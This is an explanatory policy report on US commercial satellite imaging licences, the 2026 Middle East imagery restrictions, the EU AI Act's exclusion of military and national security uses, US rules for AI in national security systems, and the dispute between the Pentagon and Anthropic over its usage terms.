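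In 2019 NOAA proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies complained that nearly all commercial systems would count as high-risk. Under the final rule, in force since July 2020, NOAA sorts them by whether customers can already get similar images elsewhere.

| Tier | Who already offers similar images | Shutter control | Special temporary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
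| 1 | Someone outside American licensing | No | No |
| 2 | Only companies with American licences | Yes | No |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | Yes, if the defence or state department asks |

The commerce secretary chooses the tier. The defence and state departments can ask for a different one, but only through an official at the rank of assistant secretary or above. If a foreign company starts selling images like those of a Tier 2 satellite, the satellite can move down to Tier 1. It does not move back up if the foreign company later goes out of business, so the government may permanently lose shutter control over a satellite.

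The system is based on the idea that a restriction is pointless if the same images are on sale abroad. This is true for a buyer who can use either supplier, but a second supplier can still help an enemy by photographing the same base on a different day. NOAA considers how often a satellite can photograph a place, but it asks whether customers would treat the two products as substitutes, which it treats as a separate question from whether they pose the same security risk.

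The defence and state departments have 21 days to say what special conditions they want for a Tier 3 satellite. These conditions last up to a year, usually counted from when the satellite starts producing usable images, and NOAA can extend them twice. The government is supposed to use the time to learn how to hide or protect what the satellite can see. The defence secretary or the secretary of state must personally request any extension beyond three years.

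NOAA promised it would "not simply impose" the conditions it received. It would check, for example, whether the risk was specific and compelling, and whether the government could deal with it in a less restrictive way. But when NOAA considers these questions, the rule requires it to accept the defence or state department's determinations as final unless someone escalates the dispute.

The time limits have had more effect. SpaceNews reported that in August 2023 NOAA removed conditions, some of which had lasted the full three years, from several companies' Tier 3 licences. The conditions had restricted radar images, frequent repeat images of the same place and images of other satellites. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that military leaders wanted some of these capabilities but also worried about secrecy. After a long wait, the companies gained the right to sell what their satellites could produce.

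### A radar company with a foreign rival

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out their own pulses. Suppose an American company wants to sell radar images at a resolution of 0.25 metres, and a foreign rival already sells them at 0.24. Before 2020, the American company might have waited 120 days or more for a licence that limited it to 0.5 metres, and it would not have known the licence conditions in advance.

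Under the current rule, an applicant can include evidence of a rival's product in its application. It can also estimate its tier beforehand from the benchmarks in NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023). If the application is complete, NOAA must confirm this by day 7, choose a tier by day 14 and decide on the licence by day 67.

The company will probably be in Tier 1, because customers can already buy slightly sharper images abroad. In that tier, it can sell images at a resolution of 0.25 metres, which show about four times as much detail in a given area as the old limit allowed. It must still obey the basic conditions, such as the limit on images of Israel, but the government cannot order it to stop photographing a war.

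The result could change if the rival photographs each place once a week and the American company can do so every hour, because NOAA might decide that weekly images are no substitute for hourly ones. If nobody else offered hourly images, the company would be in Tier 3, and the defence secretary might ask for a delay on some of its pictures. Promising to sell only weekly images would not help, because NOAA judges what a satellite can do and ignores the business plan.

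### The limit on images of Israel

Licences in every tier are subject to the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress added in 1996 to the defence authorisation act for the following year. The amendment allows the government to license satellite images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources, which in practice means foreign companies. The US has no such rule for its own territory, as the analyst Matt Korda pointed out to NPR (2023).

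A NOAA briefing (Brothers, 2020) dates the original 2-metre limit to 1998. NOAA confirmed that figure as late as October 2018, although images from the French Pléiades satellites at about half a metre had been on sale for years. The law tied the limit to the market, but someone still had to persuade officials that the market had changed.

Archaeologists made much of the case for relaxing the resolution limit on satellite images of Israel. Michael Fradley and his late colleague Andrea Zerbini worked on a project that records threatened sites in the Middle East and North Africa, and the limit made it harder to see what was happening to those sites. Fradley (2020) describes their campaign in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*. NOAA announced a new limit of 0.4 metres in June 2020 and published it in July. According to the Commerce Department's *New Limits on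 Satellite Imaging of Israel*, the limit changed because foreign companies were readily and consistently selling images of Israel at that resolution. The change allowed 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

An Israeli defence ministry official warned that terrorists could use the sharper images to pinpoint military and civilian sites, according to Israel Hayom's *'High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel'* (2020). A well-funded group could already have bought such images abroad, so the concern is more plausible for people who rely on free services such as Google Earth, which had been showing Israel at the old resolution. Congress asked NOAA to consider only whether the images were on sale, not whether people could get them for free.

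### Imagery in the wars of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US temporarily stopped Ukraine from using unclassified commercial images that the American government had bought, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid. Officials did not need the licensing rules to do this, because the government was the customer and could stop sharing what it had bought.

The restrictions during the Iran war were much broader. On 6 March 2026 the American company Planet Labs, which uses more than 200 satellites to photograph most of the world's land every day, announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. Planet said it had made the decision after talking to experts inside and outside government.

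On 4 April Planet began indefinitely withholding images of the region, including those taken since about 9 March. It told customers that the government had asked all imagery companies to do this voluntarily. It would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Shakil (2026) reports in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Planet's competitor Vantor told Reuters the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy on conflicts.

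Planet began restoring its Middle East images in July, as SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but by November there were again reports of extensive limits. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* opinion video that described restrictions over much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including areas where no American forces were officially stationed. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) noted that images of Gaza and southern Lebanon help people assess harm to civilians.

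The government was concerned that Iran would use the pictures to aim at American troops, which is a good reason for a short delay. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he doubted an indefinite hold was necessary. He suspected that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

Iran also had other sources. In May CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's images, and the US imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran. In September SatNews reported in *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) that Russia was helping too. According to a December summary by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026), Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's space office, said China could easily provide pictures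 of the same places. Planet's daily coverage is unusually good, so withholding it may still have made Iran's task harder, but nobody has published evidence of how much.

The restrictions made independent reporting harder. The *Washington Post* had to start its count of the damage to American bases with pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media, which it checked against free images from a European programme. Iran therefore influenced which damage American readers learned about. Kelevitch (2026) reports in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

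### Do the security agencies have a veto?

Security agencies do not have a veto over licences. NOAA cannot refuse one on security grounds, and it issued well over 100 between 2006 and 2020. Companies complained mainly about conditions and delays, and NOAA acknowledged that long delays had "regularly occurred" for applications to use a new kind of imaging. A condition can also be almost as bad as a refusal. A radar company whose licence barred it from selling its sharpest images could not offer the product its foreign rivals were selling.

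Since 2020, security agencies have had something close to a temporary veto over new capabilities. The defence secretary can restrict a Tier 3 satellite for three years, or for longer by personally requesting it. The Commerce Department must accept the military's reasoning unless it takes the dispute to more senior officials. A company can appeal against procedural errors but not against that reasoning. The restriction ends when a foreign competitor matches the capability, which may not take long in a fast-moving industry.

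The events of 2026 suggest that the licence now matters less than the government's influence as a customer. Shutter control did not apply to any Planet satellite in Tier 1, which may be one reason officials made a request instead of issuing an order. A request also avoided the safeguards attached to an order. No Cabinet secretary had to take personal responsibility for it, and no rule limited it to the smallest area and shortest time. Planet could have refused, but defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business.

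Congress may formalize this kind of influence. Abdel-Ghani reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate imagery companies that hold government contracts. If the plan adds imaging limits to those contracts, companies could end up accepting restrictions that NOAA has no power to impose. The committee could preserve some of the existing protection by requiring the same time limits and personal sign-off that apply to shutter control.

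## The EU AI Act and its exclusion of military and national security uses

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes, so its civilian supervisors have no say over an army's targeting software. The United States takes nearly the opposite approach to imaging satellites, letting defence officials comment on every application to operate one.

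### What the Act regulates

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems if the systems meet strict requirements. High-risk systems include many that employers, schools, police and border guards use to make decisions about people. Most other AI systems face few or no new duties, although a separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the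 Act, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

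### The wording of the exclusion

The exclusion is in Article 2(3). Legislators left the article unchanged in 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It protects member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion also covers systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU but produce output that armies or security services use there. An example would be an American system that analyses photographs for an Italian intelligence agency and for nobody else in Europe.

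The word "exclusively" matters most to sellers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a company that offers a system for identifying people at a distance to both police forces and national security agencies. The company must meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence agency's use of the same system to gather intelligence is outside the Act. The exclusion therefore applies separately to selling a system and to using it.

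Legislators explained how this works in one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret the binding articles. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* sets out what happens when a system crosses the line:

- If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.
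- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company must make sure that it complies.
- If an army or intelligence agency uses a system that a company sold for civilian purposes, that use is outside the Act.

The first rule could be awkward in an emergency. A rescue service that borrows an army's search drones during a flood should check that the drones' software complies with the Act before using them. There may be little to check, though, because software that finds people on rooftops without identifying them is probably not high-risk.

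The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it depends on the purpose of the activity rather than on who owns the system. A private contractor that gathers intelligence for the state is outside the Act, but drones that an army lends to the police are not excluded just because the army owns them. An army's own office systems are harder to classify. Unlike the US definition of national security systems, Article 2(3) does not treat routine payroll and personnel work separately. An army that uses AI to sort job applications might argue that recruiting soldiers is a defence purpose, while a rejected applicant might reply that it is ordinary employment.

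The military and national security exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to AI "systems", whereas the exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". On a plain reading, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market still has duties under the Act's chapter on those models, even if some of its customers are armies.

### Two legal grounds

The first ground for the exclusion is the EU's limited power to legislate on national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its single market, with data protection as a second basis for some of the rules on police use. Neither gives the EU an obvious power to regulate how intelligence agencies work. Recital 24 also cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of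 national security work and the national rules that already govern it.

The second ground applies to military and defence uses. According to the recital, public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. This argument is persuasive for weapons used in war, where international law already limits whom soldiers may attack and a market supervisor would have little to contribute. It is less persuasive for an army's peacetime uses of AI, such as watching the streets around a base, because international law has far fewer rules on how an army should test such a system or whom it must tell when the system makes a mistake.

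Secrecy, which mattered to the British quantum council, is at most a background reason for the AI Act's exclusion, because the legislators could have written public rules for secret uses. A lack of legal power at EU level also does not stop member states from passing AI laws for their own armies and security services.

### One model, three buyers

Suppose a French company trains an image recognition model on drone footage and sells it first to an army, then to a border police force, and finally to a farm.

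| Buyer and use | Does the Act apply? | Main duties | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, finding people and vehicles | No | None under the Act | The defence ministry and any bodies that national law provides |
| Border police, recognising people | Yes | High-risk requirements, from December 2027 at the earliest | The data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| Farm, counting sheep | Yes | Almost none | The national market surveillance authority |
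| Farm, keeping a robot from hitting people | Only in part | Safety requirements under machinery law, due by August 2028 | The authority for machinery safety |

If a company sells an AI system only to the army, the Act doesn't cover the sale or the army's use. Research and testing before the sale are also exempt, under a general exemption that applies to civilian developers as well. If the company advertised the same product to police forces, it would have to comply with the Act as a seller, but the army's use would still be exempt.

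The sale to the border police brings the system within the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists detecting, recognising or identifying people in border control as a high-risk use, except for checks on travel documents. The company will have to manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and enable human oversight. The system is still high-risk if an officer checks every alert, because the category depends on what the system is for.

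Member states must assign supervision of border systems to their data protection authority or a similarly independent body. If the buyer were Frontex, the EU's border agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor would have this role. Under the 2026 amendments, if the company had built the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the company, while the national authority would still supervise the border police.

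The timing also weakens the protection. If the border police bought the system today, the high-risk requirements wouldn't apply to it until 2 August 2030, unless someone significantly changed its design. The bans apply in the meantime, including the ban on police identifying people in public places in real time, which has exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats.

The earlier sale to the army might even help the company delay compliance. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the grace period for existing systems depends on when a company first put that type and model on the market. If the army bought its copy in 2026 and a private security firm bought one in 2028, the company could argue that the system was already on the market before the deadline. The legislators did not say whether a sale outside the Act counts. A supervisor might answer that moving from military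 to civilian work is itself a significant change. The question matters more for the security firm than for the border police, because only systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless.

On the farm, the model counts sheep from the air. The Act still applies, but it gives animals no rights and the system is almost certainly not high-risk, so the farmer and the company have few obligations. If the farmer used the model to stop a weeding robot before it hit a worker, stricter safety requirements would apply, mainly from the EU's machinery rules. The 2026 amendments moved AI in machinery to those rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent requirements in place.

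The Act's supervisors would have no reason to ask whether the sheep counter could still recognise tanks, because they deal with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the farmer's use threatens none of these. Export controls might apply if the farmer sent the software abroad, but not if the farmer sold it to a neighbour. As with the British start-up's quantum sensor, no official has to consider what the next buyer might do with it.

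### National security and public security

A government could try to keep the border system outside the Act by saying that it uses the system only for national security. Whether this would work depends largely on how the EU's Court of Justice defines "national security".

The leading case is *La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020. French and Belgian laws required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. The governments argued that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court disagreed because the laws imposed duties on private companies. It held that the EU's rules on communications privacy exclude only measures a state carries out itself, without placing such duties on companies.

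The Court also distinguished national security from public security. National security concerns "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", and covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Public security covers the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crimes. The distinction affected when a state could order companies to keep everyone's records. It could do so for a limited time if it faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable, but not to fight crime, even serious crime.

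The AI Act depends on the distinction between public security and national security, because it excludes national security uses but defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security. The Act applies when a police force uses face recognition to look for a murderer, but not when an intelligence service uses it to look for people planning a coup. Terrorism is harder to classify, since both police and intelligence services work on it and the Act has specific rules for police who use real-time face recognition to prevent an attack.

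Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exclusion may be narrower than it looks. It covers private contractors as well as the state, which arguably conflicts with the Court's ruling. That ruling rests partly on the EU treaties, so it ranks above the Act. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that anyone can apply the distinction between present, foreseeable and general threats in advance. A company has to decide whether its product falls under the Act before selling it, but the type of threat depends on events after the sale.

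The second argument is more convincing than the first. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a different law, on privacy in communications, and legislators are usually free to decide what a new law does not cover. The Court therefore seems more likely to read "national security" narrowly, as it has tended to do with security exceptions, than to strike out the words "regardless of the type of entity". The European Commission already leans toward a narrow reading. Its non-binding guidelines repeat the Court's definition and its warning that a national security purpose does not by itself free a state from EU law. They also place Frontex and the police agency Europol within the Act. A government that called routine border checks "national security" would have difficulty defending that description in court.

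The ruling has a more certain effect through data protection law. If an intelligence agency's AI relies on records that phone companies had to hand over, EU data protection rules still apply to the companies' handling of those records, regardless of the AI Act's exclusion. These rules can limit which data the agency gets, but they don't require the agency to show that its AI is accurate.

### What is meant to cover the gap

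Member states' own laws are the main substitute for the Act. The US has published rules for AI in its national security systems, but the EU leaves the decision whether to write such rules to each of its 27 members. Most already have laws on what their intelligence services may collect and who oversees them. Those laws mostly govern surveillance powers, so a service could have a valid warrant for every photograph it holds and still search them with poor software.

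In armed conflict, international humanitarian law requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whether or not they use AI. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which binds every EU member state, also requires governments to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The army in the example would probably have to conduct this review if its image recognition model guided missiles. The duty is less clear if the model only sorts reconnaissance photographs for an analyst, although a mistake at that stage could also lead to an attack on the wrong building. Governments do not have to publish these reviews, so outsiders rarely know how thorough they are.

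Defence procurement gives the army more detailed control. Its contract could require the company to show how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, keep records of errors and let officers switch the system off. An army has good reason to ask for this because soldiers also suffer when equipment fails. But it does not have the same interest in protecting others, such as villagers under the drone's flight path. The EU's directive on defence procurement mainly sets out how governments must award contracts and lets them decide what the product must do. Governments can also bypass its procedures when essential security interests require it.

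The European Defence Fund, through which the EU supports joint military research and development, may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. It may fund defences against such weapons. Officials also screen proposals for ethical problems. The company could therefore get a grant to improve its recognition model, but not to build a weapon that used the model to choose and kill people by itself. These conditions apply only to projects the fund supports, so a government that paid for the same weapon from its own budget would not have to meet them.

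Together these rules cover much of what armies do in war but less of what intelligence services do at home. None of them guarantees a documented assessment that an outside supervisor can demand to see, which the Act will require for high-risk civilian systems.

### Who notices when a system changes hands

Neither Article 2(3) nor Recital 24 makes any public body responsible for tracking systems that move from military to civilian use. The border police in the example have to make sure that the former military system complies, and their supervisor can investigate if it learns of a problem, perhaps from a complaint, a journalist or the company's own paperwork.

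The Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. This would be a natural place to record earlier military use, but companies do not have to register whether an army used the system first. Entries for police and border systems go into a restricted section that the public cannot read. A system later used on a farm normally does not have to be registered.

Supervisors have some means of catching a company that calls its product "military" to avoid the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base a product's purpose on everything the company publishes about it, including sales material. A line in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The draft does not deal with military products, but the same approach would make it hard to describe a system as exclusively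 military while showing it to border guards at a trade fair. Under the draft, buyers can also take on a seller's duties if they change a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

These powers have an effect only if authorities use them. About a year after the first bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them, and that enforcement was spread across many national bodies. Authorities that have not publicly enforced the bans are unlikely to be looking for old army software.

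### Is the exclusion too wide, or does it hardly matter?

Rights groups think the exclusion is too wide. Verfassungsblog lists the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum among its critics. The groups fear that governments will invoke national security to use intrusive AI in ordinary policing or at borders. Their concern is greater because the Act does not define national security and member states have no common definition. Critics can point to Pegasus, the Israeli-made spyware that infected the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in several EU countries. Some of those countries' governments cited national security when EU institutions asked about it.

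Some defence analysts have the opposite complaint. Deborah Cheverton argued in 2025 that civilian AI rules affect defence anyway, through markets and suppliers. Armies buy much of their AI from companies that mostly serve civilian customers. Such a company could build one version that meets the Act's requirements and another that does not, but it would then have to test and maintain two products. If it builds only one, the army gets a product designed for civilian rules that no defence official helped to write. If complying with those rules is expensive enough, some suppliers may leave the market, leaving the army fewer to choose from.

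Vogiatzoglou, who is closer to the rights groups, also expects economics to limit use of the exclusion. Building systems solely for national security to escape the Act may not be profitable, particularly since the Act's requirements are fairly basic and already contain exceptions for the police.

The market argument is plausible for system design. A company that has improved its training data and documentation for the border police has little reason to remove the improvements before selling to the army. The argument is less convincing for companies that sell only to armies and for agencies that write their own software. Nobody can yet measure the effect on high-risk systems, because the requirements that should cause it do not apply until December 2027.

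But the rights groups are mostly worried about how governments use AI, and market pressure does little about that. A face recognition system can meet every technical requirement in the Act and still let an intelligence service follow a peaceful protester through a city. The Act bans the police from doing this in real time except in narrow circumstances, and even then they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority. An intelligence service acting for genuine national security purposes only has to follow its national law. The exclusion therefore makes the most difference for uses that the legislators considered dangerous enough to ban.

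Cheverton's point still gives defence ministries a reason to help write the unfinished technical standards. The standards will not formally apply to the ministries, but the ministries' suppliers will probably follow them for years.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Governments began signing it in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely, just as the UN's AI panel excludes military matters.

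Governments do not have to apply the convention when they use AI to protect their national security interests, but they must still act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition.

The condition mostly repeats obligations that governments already had. Vogiatzoglou notes that the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all EU member states, does not exclude national security, and finds such an exclusion hard to justify in a newer treaty from the same organisation. Under the older convention, a state can limit privacy for security reasons but must show that the limit is lawful and necessary. A person tracked by an intelligence service using AI could therefore take a case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts, even if neither the AI Act nor the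 new convention applied. They would usually first have to find out about the tracking or show that they were at risk of it.

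## US rules for AI in national security systems and the Anthropic dispute

While the EU left military and intelligence uses of AI to its member states, the US government planned two sets of rules from the start. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for guidance on how federal agencies should use AI, and asked his national security staff for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but both sets of rules remained in place for a time.

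### The civilian guidance and its exclusion

OMB issued its guidance in March 2024. In April 2025, under Trump, it replaced that guidance with a version that puts more weight on adopting AI quickly but still includes the main safeguard, which requires agencies to take precautions before using "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system, assess its likely effects, train the staff who run it and give the people affected a way to appeal.

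An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution that would increase the overall risk to people or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, notes that agencies must publicly report these waivers and justify them. Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to include a use if they are unsure whether it counts.

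Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) explains that both versions exclude AI that is part of a national security system, the legal category for intelligence, military command and weapons systems. The public inventory also leaves out all AI use by the intelligence agencies. The civilian guidance applied when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the AI model Claude in 2025, but it would not apply if an intelligence agency used Claude to sort intercepted messages, and the inventory would not list that use.

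### The framework of October 2024

Biden signed the national security memorandum, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The White House published detailed rules the same day in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The legal information service DataGuidance describes the framework as the counterpart to OMB's guidance.

The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing human control from the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

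Agencies had to follow minimum precautions for "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people by their faces in real time for military action. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, agencies could seek an annual waiver, for example when a precaution would increase the risk to safety or privacy.

| | Civilian guidance (2025 version) | National security framework (2024) | Trump's memorandum (June 2026) |
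|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No list | A list of specific bans | No list, but general bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Risk assessment | Before high-impact uses | Before high-impact uses | Testing required, with details left to later rules |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, and the agency reports publicly | Chief AI officer decides, for up to a year | Only for contracts with banned suppliers, for up to a year |
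| Inventory | Yearly and public | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | Left to later rules |
| Publication | Guidance, inventories and waivers | The framework itself | The memorandum, but not its classified annex |

On paper, the national security rules were stricter than OMB's civilian rules in one respect, because only they included a list of banned uses. But several of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that neither the memorandum nor the framework put significant new restrictions on AI-controlled drones. The rules differed more in who could check compliance, since a journalist could read a civilian agency's waivers, while military and intelligence agencies mostly reported to the White House.

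### What remains in December 2026

Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That presumably includes the framework, which he did not name but which was the main guidance issued under NSM-25. Agencies may still have internal rules that they wrote to comply with the framework and have not yet rewritten.

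Trump's memorandum tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. The White House argued that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dependent on single suppliers.

Most of the detail was to come later. OMB and the committee that writes binding rules for national security systems had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in those systems that was as consistent as appropriate with the civilian guidance. That could restore many of the 2024 precautions, such as testing before use, but not the specific bans, because the civilian guidance has none. The White House also promised a classified annex by the same date, and outsiders cannot tell whether it adds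 limits or loosens them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump told agencies to respect constitutional rights but gave them little guidance on how to do so. The 2024 framework was at least specific enough for an inspector to check an agency's conduct against it. A general instruction to obey the law is harder to use that way because the agency's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows.

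### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current published version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area and chooses which vehicle to hit is autonomous, unlike one that a pilot steers to a target.

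The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet this standard by deciding where and when to release the drone and what kinds of target it may attack. The military must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, check that it will behave as expected against an enemy who adapts, and train the people who use it.

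Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice:

- before formal development, from the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
- before use in the field, from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews, though not the separate legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. A person supervising such a system can intervene but may not have time to approve every shot.

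Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations. A weapon could therefore need high-level approval in one agency and not in another. The 2024 framework applied to intelligence agencies but had no equivalent review for autonomous weapons.

Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review the policy every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Three months after the deadline, there is no public sign of the new version, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

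The military is already moving to expand its use of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials have set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed this autumn. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the directive's definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. This matters because a weapon's category determines whether it needs a senior review.

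### The two limits Anthropic wanted

Anthropic, which makes Claude, began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

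In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine many such purchases into a detailed record of someone's life.

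The Pentagon's main argument was that it, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In January 2026 he had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Under Directive 3000.09, the military may use an autonomous weapon that passes its reviews, so Anthropic's terms could have forbidden something that the Pentagon's own process had approved. Voters would have had no say in that decision, whereas they can remove a president who approves a bad weapon.

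Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

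The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a message to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safety measures in that deal as "safety theater".

### Two designations under two laws

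On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote both to keep dangerous technology out of government systems, but the laws define the risk differently and send legal challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
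| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same, but ending "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Systems covered | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

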